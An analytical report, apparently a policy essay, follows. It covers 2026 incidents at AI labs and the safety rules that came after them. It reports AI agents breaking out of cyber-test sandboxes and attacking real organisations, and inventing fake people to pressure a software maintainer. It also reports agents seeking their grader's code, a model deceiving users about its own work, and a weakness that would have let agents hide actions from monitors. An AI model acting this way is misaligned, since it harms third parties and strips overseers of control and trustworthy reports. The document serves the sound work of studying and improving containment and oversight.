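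OpenAI had reasons both to overstate and to understate the setback to its research, so its claim could be too high or too low. After its models had attacked another company, it had reason to show that it was making a real sacrifice. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Heath thought that a listed company making the same move would have seen a strong market reaction. The delays are credible, because OpenAI named particular runs and later reported when the largest one restarted. Only OpenAI can judge at present whether the setback was large, and it may not have the records to judge this well. Los Alamos didn't, and its two official estimates differed by a factor of three.

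In early September Altman told Axios (2026) that he suspected progress on alignment and safety would set the company's speed from then on. If he is right, an extra month of capabilities work would not have brought the next model out much sooner, because the safety work would have held up its release anyway. Delays in safety research would then matter most, so OpenAI's decision to move that work first would also make sense for speed.

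## July to September 2026: stricter rules for testing dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could attack software. By the end of July, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had found similar trouble in the same kind of test.

Such tests are hard to make safe because of what they measure. A lab wants to know the most a model could do for a criminal who got past its safeguards, so testers switch off the classifiers that would normally block an attack. Human hackers look things up and download tools, so some testers let the model use the internet too. They tell it to break into something, leave it to work for hours, and repeat the test many times. Each of these choices makes the measurement more accurate but also raises the risk of an accident. A lab can't easily do without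 the results because it uses them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

### The July incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day, it had found six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems, belonging to three organizations. In all six, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The models could reach the internet, although their prompts said they couldn't. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took a real company's credentials and reached a database holding several hundred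 rows of its data. The two organizations that Anthropic initially managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

The first search missed a batch of runs. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which it had found while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work and found no other cases as serious.

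AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cyber exercise, with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

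Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 by Claude Mythos 5 (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was one run in 35 (3%). The 21% may be misleading because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

AISI dates this behaviour to July 25–28, after OpenAI's disclosure and after Anthropic had stopped its own cyber tests. It isn't clear whether AISI knew by then what Anthropic had found. AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

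### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. It soon restarted the internal ones, but outside tests of unreleased models stayed paused for longer. The outside tests had resumed by August 31, so they were paused for at most 39 days. Anthropic did not give the exact date they resumed.

During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. When Anthropic searched recent internal tests, it found no model that had broken through a sandbox to reach outside systems, but it found several faulty settings that models had used. Some of the time lost to the pause therefore went into fixing faults that had not yet caused an incident.

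Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. This pause stopped training on those environments, whereas the April freeze had stopped only changes to environments. A classifier is harder to add to training than to a test, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier flags it may learn to avoid detection. Anthropic said it had modified the classifier to remove that incentive, but did not say how.

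Most RL had resumed by August 31. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the classifier. Anthropic did not say how many there were or how much training they usually accounted for. If they were mostly for security work, which seems likely, the pause would have held back the models' hacking skills more than their general progress.

### No internet by default

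Anthropic then asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that it said it was also following. No evaluator seems to have published what these practices cost, so the calculations below use invented numbers for a small evaluator with five engineers.

The main rule is that a cyber test should run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. This setup would have prevented both the accidental opening at Irregular and the deliberate one at AISI. The keys that give access to the model must stay outside the sandbox. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that attackers stole one of these keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit. METR increased its spending on security after this theft and a second attempt on its systems in May, so at least one evaluator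 faced rising costs before Anthropic announced its rules.

A sealed test requires the evaluator to guess which tools the model will need and copy them in beforehand. If the evaluator guesses wrong, the model may fail for lack of a program that any real attacker could download in a minute, and its score will be too low. A shared store of software inside the lab can also give models a way to escape the test or communicate with each other. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that OpenAI's agents used one as a message board. The safest arrangement is probably a separate, read-only copy of the software for each run, which takes more storage and upkeep.

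Anthropic allows exceptions for tests that need the internet. It will work with the evaluator to see whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. This is sensible, but it gives Anthropic a say in how realistic tests of its own models can be.

### Checking the seal and attacking the sandbox

An evaluator must also verify the sandbox's settings before every evaluation. Anthropic and Irregular could each have discovered that the sandbox had internet access, but neither did for months. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that Irregular was also the outside testing firm in incidents at OpenAI and Meta. Country News reports that OpenAI described its Irregular incident as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. When several labs use one supplier, the same kind of mistake can affect them all.

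The simplest check is a script that tries to reach an outside address from each machine, which takes seconds. A thorough check also has to cover shared services with their own connections. If that takes one engineer two days per environment, an evaluator with ten environments would use 20 of the 50 engineer-days it has in the two weeks before a model's release. A large lab could automate the checks and spread the work of doing so over hundreds of tests.

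Before the real runs, the evaluator should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's settings and then try to escape. The evaluator should run these tests without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and should tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. Anthropic had OpenAI's case in mind, in which models escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw that checking the settings would not have revealed.

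Anthropic recommends long trials because evaluations can involve thousands of runs. If a model escapes in one run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one escape in *n* trial runs is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

| Runs | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An evaluator that does 100 trial runs will therefore probably see nothing wrong, and an escape will probably occur if it then does 2,000 real runs. To be 95% sure of finding the flaw first, it needs about 3,000 trials. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 10 hours each, 3,000 trials would take 30,000 hours of machine time, and five people could not closely supervise them. Most small evaluators will have to use shorter trials and rely on the second sandbox.

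### Tasks that can be solved

Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that each challenge can be solved in principle, because an agent that can't reach its target tends to look for another route. In one of the July incidents, a model that couldn't reach the fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets before breaking into a real company's application. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly suggested that the task had no solution within its bounds. OpenAI's test also included tasks that may have been impossible.

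The surest way to prove that a task can be solved is to have someone solve it. If an expert needs two days for each of 40 tasks, that takes 80 working days, or more than three weeks for all five engineers. Writing a task around a planted weakness is quicker, because the author already knows a solution and can check it with a script. But testers most want to know whether a model can find flaws that nobody has found before, and they cannot prove in advance that real software contains one. A strict reading of the rule would exclude those tests. The words "in principle" allow a looser reading, under which the evaluator confirms that the target is running and reachable.

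Agents are less likely to go out of bounds when their task is solvable, but AISI found that some did so even when they had the instructions they needed. It may also help to give the model a command for giving up, which should take very little work to add. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

### A written scope

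Under the new rules, every prompt should list the permitted targets, actions and parts of the network. Anthropic's earlier prompts set no limit on where a model could look for the hidden data. Evaluators should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim can be false. The claim about internet access was false at Irregular, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

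This rule slows research less than the others but is probably the least dependable. When Anthropic reran parts of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once it had clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour as the evidence that the systems were real became clearer, and stopped only when it was unmistakable. According to Country News, OpenAI said both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions at AISI had used the internet in ways the prompt forbade, but AISI said it had not specifically told agents to stay off the open internet. The prompts may have differed between runs, or the two organizations may have read the same prompt differently. A precise written scope would at least prevent that kind of disagreement.

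The scope also changes what the test measures. A model that obeys a list of forbidden targets may leave some of its abilities unused, and a criminal would not give it such a list. For most purposes the loss is small, because testers can put everything they want attacked inside the permitted area.

### Live monitoring

The last rule requires a monitor that is given the test's scope, watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes outside that scope. AISI had no monitor built for its test. A general security alarm went off on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after its tests, and took about seven months to find the January incident. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the lack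 of monitoring was the failure common to all the recent cases, and that tests should not be run without it.

Someone has to respond to the alarms, and covering all 168 hours of a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, which is nearly the small evaluator's whole staff. The evaluator can avoid night shifts if the monitor stops runs automatically and people review them in the morning, but false alarms will then end some good runs. If the monitor wrongly stops one action in 10,000 and a run has 2,000 actions, about 18% of runs will end this way. Longer runs will be wrongly stopped more often, and those may be the ones in which a capable model was making progress. The evaluator must repeat the wrongly stopped runs or accept a score that is too low.

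When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents it already knew about, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. A monitor that watches network traffic is harder to mislead this way, and unusual traffic set off AISI's alarm. A small evaluator that can afford only one good monitor should probably use it on network traffic.

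### The outside reviews

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September it had changed its mind, and thought the models had read the evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task. A sealed sandbox might have been enough if the settings alone had been at fault, so the revised explanation makes a stronger case for the other rules.

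METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. Anthropic promised it transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. METR had already said that investigators would need, among other things, to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). In July, Anthropic had talked of letting METR sample the relevant models. AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident. METR runs tests of this kind itself, and its first scan found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

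Two of METR's autumn publications cover other subjects, though it would be easy to mistake them for the result. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, although it made no redactions. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

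### Does a lab that tests less know less?

A lab that pauses testing loses time but gets the same information later, provided it also pauses the model's training and use by staff. If either continues, the lab knows less about the model than it should during the pause. Anthropic paused only some of its training, but its own cyber tests restarted quickly, so for up to 39 days it mainly lacked outside testers' findings. Those findings have some value, because Anthropic says outside testers offer more varied environments than it could build alone.

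Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, the day after it announced that outside tests had resumed. Unless those tests had restarted well before the announcement, outside testers had little time to examine the model's cyber capabilities. AISI did not get to test it before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not explained why, and no public evidence connects the decision to the new rules.

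Less realistic tests could leave a longer-lasting gap. A score from a sealed test is best treated as a minimum, since an attacker with internet access could presumably do at least as well, but nobody knows how much to add. Sealed tests also missed the behaviour that caused alarm in July. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of it. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds, until one arose by accident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AISI's experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

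The objection to a test like AISI's is that it produces the harm it is supposed to measure. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the July incidents, so those attacks happened only because the models were being tested. The people affected had not agreed to take part. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in cyber tests.

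Sealed tests can largely reveal the same behaviour, which makes that position easier to hold. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often attacked in their simulations even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This is a good reason not to dismiss such results, and they advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

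Both teams built their simulations after the incidents had shown them what to look for, and a sealed test is less likely to reveal something its designers never imagined. When testers know what they are looking for, they have safer ways to make a test realistic than giving the model open internet access. AISI is building network controls that would limit a test to the parts of the internet its designers can justify using. Testers could also pay a few software maintainers to take part in a test of whether a model would deceive them, though this would cost more than open access.

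## September and October 2026: a second OpenAI pause and the dispute over outside evaluators

On September 20, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, one of its research models reached the internet from an environment that should have kept it offline. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused most other work with its most capable models. Eight days earlier, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators need wide access to judge how well a lab contains its models, but giving them that access makes theft harder to prevent.

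### The September 20 escape

The model was learning to search the web in an environment that contained only saved pages. It had to find information about a person using biographical details and clues in a blog post. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines, but the requests failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026).

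OpenAI's August rules had allowed saved pages as a substitute for the live web, but in this case the poor results gave the model a reason to look elsewhere. It did so even though, according to OpenAI, the reward signal correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI said it would not resume training that model, so it lost whatever it had spent on the run.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. If this alert had top priority, this delay was about five times the 30 minutes the August rules allowed. Detection had clearly improved since May, when OpenAI's first sighting of escaping agents produced no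 result for weeks, and stopping a run was now the weaker part of the system.

### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" applies only to inference or to all three. If it applies to all three, pretraining could have continued, since a model in pretraining uses no tools. When OpenAI described the restart, it mentioned only RL training and internal inference, which fits that reading. The pause also seems to have affected staff who use the best models for everyday work, whereas the first stoppage in July applied to OpenAI's research clusters.

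Press accounts differed on the cause of the pause. The Insider, a Russian news site, connected it to reports that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites. OpenAI had confirmed that week that agents had accessed sites including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to a separate event, the escape on September 20. The second account is better supported, because the report's conditions for restarting addressed the gap the model had used to escape. The week's other disclosures may still have made it easier for managers to stop more than one run.

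The incident report set two conditions: OpenAI would confirm that it had closed the gap and would do more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). A spokesperson gave Axios a broader condition, that training would resume only with "additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place".

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on October 1, which it described as 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). That count starts on September 20, when OpenAI stopped the first run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, and Kahn (2026) reported it on September 26 in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, so the other work stopped for between five and 11 days.

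OpenAI used the time to set teams of agents to work on escaping from its research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the settings of OpenAI's own services. These let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. The August rebuild had missed all of these problems, so the search was worth much more than fixing the single gap would have been.

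OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down runs. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult one may exist. The spokesperson had named alignment improvements as a condition for restarting, but the Tribune's account of the restart does not mention any.

OpenAI's frontier training now takes place without live internet access, an approach that *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes as building an offline world. In August, OpenAI still allowed some research to fetch live pages case by case.

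OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard, which gives no figure. The two-week RL pause in the summer and the September pause add up to 19 to 25 days. If both affected the same models, OpenAI lost roughly a quarter to a third of the RL training time available between July 20 and October 1. It probably lost a smaller share of its research as a whole, because other work continued.

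The amount of computing that OpenAI moved to safety work is less certain. According to a claim attributed to Mark Chen, one of its research leaders, 5 to 10% of computing moved from training to safety. Neither the figure nor the purpose of the computing has been confirmed, and OpenAI's August post on the stoppage did not give a share. Adding this figure to the 20% monitoring overhead could count the same computing twice, because monitoring may account for the whole shift. At a 20% overhead, monitoring takes 5 to 10% of a lab's total computing when monitored inference makes up roughly a quarter to a half of the planned work.

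### A safety case before each run

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents would ideally be safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star".

Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but their use in AI is at an early stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about them nascent. Before OpenAI proposed applying them to training, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training, so a model that passed would still need separate approval before staff or customers used it.

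The first two columns below are based on The Indian Express' report on OpenAI's guidelines, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The third column is an estimate of how much of the work a lab would have to repeat.

| Part of the case | Evidence | Work for each new run |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Reviews of the training tasks, graders that penalise cheating, tests with thresholds that block the run | Most of it, because the tasks and the model change |
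| Containment | Attacks on the sandboxes, and on every service the model could touch, by saved versions of frontier models | Little, until models become noticeably more capable |
| Monitoring | Live monitoring, alerts that pause a run automatically, records that nobody can alter | Little, though the monitors use computing throughout |

The guidelines also call for a written account of remaining risks, a way for staff to record dissent, the ability to return to an earlier version of the model, and an investigation after any misalignment incident.

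OpenAI already had some kind of safety case for the September 20 run. According to the company's summary, the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. The summary does not mention the ability to stop the run quickly, which turned out to matter most once the model was online.

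Writing the assumptions down was still useful, because OpenAI could tell that its other runs might depend on the assumption that had failed. If they all used the same network filtering, a single gap in it undermined the case for all of them. Sharing one argument between runs saves a lot of paperwork, but the runs may then have to stop together.

How much the reviews delay research depends on whether training waits for them. OpenAI's word "continuing" suggests checks during a run as well as before it. In an invented example, a lab plans a 60-day run and reviews its safety case once before the start and three times during training, with each review taking three days. If training always waits, the run takes 72 days, or 20% longer. If it waits only for the first review, the run takes 63 days. A failed later review would then waste up to three days of training, so if one in ten failed, the lab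 would expect to lose about one more day.

Carrying on with training makes sense when the questions are about alignment, because the lab can go back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did in February. It is a poor response to doubts about containment, because going back does not undo what a model has done to someone else's computers. OpenAI also wants to test containment with checkpoints from the frontier runs, which do not exist until training has begun. A lab can therefore prepare much of the case during pretraining, but it cannot finish it then.

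Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines name OpenAI's own research lead, head of safety and chief scientist as approvers. He would add the board and ordinary technical staff so that approval did not rest with one layer of management. He would also count failed attempts to misbehave as incidents. Under that rule, the model's first failed requests to outside search engines would have counted as an incident on September 20, before it got through.

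In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The advisory group consists of OpenAI leaders, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has long let senior management reject the group's recommendations. The new process requires more evidence, but the people who assess it still work for OpenAI, which wants the run to go ahead.

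David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that AI companies are not nearly careful enough, and that the remedy has to go beyond specific rules or new laws and change the culture. His doubts deserve some weight because he had written the kind of document a safety case would draw on. Written cases could still help in a poor safety culture, but only if outsiders can see them and compare the recorded assumptions with what later happened.

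### GPT-6.1 Astra

Also in late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the Astra model it had launched less than a month before. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had got worse in two ways. It was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models it had paused after the September 20 escape.

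OpenAI lost a product and the RL training that went into it. It hopes to reuse the base model for further RL runs, so it has not wasted the pretraining, which is normally the larger expense. If tests during the run had revealed the deception, the company could have stopped earlier and lost less, which is the best commercial argument for its safety-case proposal.

Altman said the decision was part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. If so, a lab without a safety policy might have made the same choice, and only part of the loss is attributable to safety controls. In its November post, however, OpenAI listed the model as one it held back to meet its safety standards, and said these requirements slow releases. Neither account gives the revenue OpenAI expected from the model.

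### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team from an outside body such as METR. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He committed Anthropic to it regardless of what others did, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow (NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026)).

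Employees at both companies were surprised, and little was ready, according to people close to them who spoke to El Cronista, an Argentine newspaper. Amodei's version of access included login credentials, laptops, entry to the offices and use of internal tools. Some staff feared that this would make their most valuable technology less secure, and one described the plan as a source of conflict. OpenAI, meanwhile, had spent recent months restricting what its own employees could access, to protect its intellectual property and to keep a rogue employee from tampering with its systems.

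These objections come from unnamed people, and staff anywhere may dislike having an inspector in the building. But the objections are consistent with the advice labs have received since 2024 on preventing theft, which is to let fewer people see sensitive work.

### The case for letting outsiders in

OpenAI's handling of its incidents is the best argument on the other side. It acknowledged some of them, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had reported them publicly (The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*). Its officials also knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said this was not a security incident. On September 16 it published a framework for disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports, but it still chooses what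 to include. Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, told NPR that the public was relying on developers to assess incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that in recent cases they had done neither.

Outsiders have also corrected a lab's explanation. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined tens of thousands of records from more than 1,200 agents. OpenAI had first indicated that the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their test. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to cheat, and that most of those involved were trying to get the source code of the program that would grade them. As a containment measure, moving the answers somewhere safer would therefore not stop agents from seeking the grader's code.

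OpenAI gave the investigators laptops loaded with evidence, let them work at its headquarters and allowed them to interview staff. This is a plausible compromise between scrutiny and secrecy, but it let the company decide what they could examine. The review covered only certain dates connected with the break-in, and no outside investigators examined the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because the team had relied so heavily on AI to review the material.

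### How much an evaluator needs to see

"Employee-like" access can mean very different things. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an institute for AI verification and evaluation, told El Cronista that most outside organizations have far less access than the full-time employee with the fewest permissions. Even the lowest level of staff access would therefore be a large increase for most of them. But in a lab that compartmentalizes its work, an ordinary employee sees only what their own team is doing. An evaluator with the same access could not judge how the lab trains its models, because that would require wider access than almost anyone on the staff has.

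Suppose a lab has 20 compartments and admits five evaluators. If every evaluator can enter all 20, a thief who compromises one evaluator can reach everything. Limiting each evaluator to four compartments would reduce that exposure to a fifth of the lab's secrets, but no evaluator would see the whole lab. OpenAI had several warnings before the July break-in, and nobody put them together in time. An evaluator who sees only four compartments could easily miss a similar pattern.

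A lab can avoid much of the conflict between scrutiny and secrecy by matching evaluators' access to their task. To check whether staff followed a rule, an evaluator needs alert records, approvals and the safety case, most of which would be of little use to a rival. Investigating an incident also requires transcripts and probably a chance to run the model, which the lab can provide on its own machines without handing over the weights. Amodei also wants evaluators to assess training pipelines. This is harder to reconcile with secrecy because the pipelines contain the methods that compartments exist to protect, and an evaluator who works at several labs could remember one company's methods and carry them to another.

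A sensible lab might therefore give all its evaluators broad access to safety records and show its training methods to only one or two of them, after the same background checks as its most trusted staff. Very few additional people would learn the methods, but much of the judgment about training would be left to those one or two evaluators, so their independence would matter a great deal.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has accused METR of being tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and requires its staff to declare conflicts of interest. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who used to work at AISI, raised a broader objection, telling El Cronista that evaluators have only the access companies choose to give them and that governments should decide that access instead. He also thinks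 relying on evaluations misplaces the burden of proof, because it treats systems as safe until someone shows they are dangerous. Safety cases would move the burden to the developer, but under OpenAI's proposal the developer would also decide whether it had met that burden.

### What has happened since

In September, Anthropic told El Cronista that it planned to embed an evaluator soon. Anthropic's agreement with METR over the Claude incidents goes further than OpenAI's August arrangement, but it began as an investigation of particular events. In October, US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, including confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

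On October 22, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review they had carried out at OpenAI earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The finding supports both sides of the argument about access, because OpenAI learned of a serious weakness by letting outsiders look, but for a time a few more people knew how to get past its monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it had in use. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published the results, three weeks after frontier training had resumed.

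## October to December 2026: Anthropic delays its next model to tighten security

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to make its model weights harder to steal and its models' behaviour more reliable. The company first told investors on October 26, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for its share sale. Amodei told the public in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading.

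Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. Smaller research projects continued, according to the Indian news site Sambad English. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one model while testing continued. Pretraining had not begun, so Anthropic didn't have to interrupt a run or throw any work away, although some headlines described the delay as a halt to training, including NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

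The delay resembles the pause Anthropic had promised under its old policy, but no promise required this one. OpenAI may have been slowing down too. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that OpenAI announced a similar step for its next flagship model a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared.

The dates Anthropic published allow for a delay of anywhere from six to 13 weeks. The longest would be 91 days, if a start on November 1 moved to January 31. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

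### Restricted clusters

Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. A large pretraining run suits such a cluster fairly well, because engineers settle most of the code beforehand and few people need access once the run starts. The restrictions matter most when something goes wrong. If a run on 100,000 chips stops while an engineer waits for permission to inspect it, each hour of waiting costs $200,000 at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour.

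The company also plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its methods, as Mathur reported. This will probably burden researchers more than the restrictions on the clusters for large runs do. A lab can protect its weights by guarding only its best models, since a small test model is hardly worth stealing. But the code that trained the small model may contain the methods for the next large one. Researchers try new methods on many small models first, changing the code as they go, so a lab that wants to protect its methods has to restrict those experiments too. If 200 researchers each lost 20 minutes a day to the restrictions (both figures are invented), the lab would lose the work of about eight full-time researchers.

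Anthropic may already have a better estimate from the work it ran in its prototype high-security environments, but it has not published one.

### Fixing and replacing software

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was representative of what the rest of the industry was finding with AI. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. If each fix took an average of one hour, the total would have been about nine engineer-years. At one working day each, it would have been about 72. Claude could have written many of the fixes, but somebody still has to check that they don't break experiments that relied on the old behaviour.

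The total also doesn't show how many flaws remain. Knowing how quickly new ones turn up would help. If each month's search finds half as many serious flaws as the last, Anthropic is probably running out of flaws that its methods can find. If the rate is steady, there may be thousands more.

Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write. Labs depend on a lot of outside code, and a flaw in any of it, like the one OpenAI's agents found in Brotli, may give a thief or an escaping model a way through a lab's defenses.

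A replacement library can cause trouble for researchers even when it works. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers, and these differences can grow over a long training run. A researcher who changes libraries halfway through a project may have to repeat earlier experiments to compare them with new ones. Tools from other laboratories may also stop running because they depend on the library Anthropic removed.

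New software is not always safer. Thousands of people have looked for flaws in the most popular packages, while only Anthropic's staff and models would examine the replacements, and Claude may miss mistakes in its own code. But a company can leave out every feature it doesn't need, which gives attackers less to exploit. Replacing small packages that few people have examined is therefore probably a better use of time than rewriting large ones.

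### Checking new methods before using them

Before Anthropic uses a significant advance in its training methods, it now assesses the advance for safety and "monitorability", which is how well people or programs can follow what a model is doing. For example, a team might find a way for a model to reason in strings of numbers instead of sentences, using a fifth less computing. The new model would cost less to run, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning could no longer understand it.

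Such a check delays research more if it finishes after a pretraining run has begun, because a lab largely fixes the recipe for the run beforehand. A two-week assessment causes little delay if it finishes a month before the start, but if it finishes a week after, the new method may have to wait for the next model. Moving the start to January therefore gives Anthropic more time to assess methods that would otherwise have missed the run.

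Many improvements in AI are small, so a review limited to "significant" changes can miss them. Twenty changes that each save 1% of the computing may together alter a model more than one change that a reviewer would examine, but checking all 20 would slow the researchers much more than checking only the one.

### Moving staff

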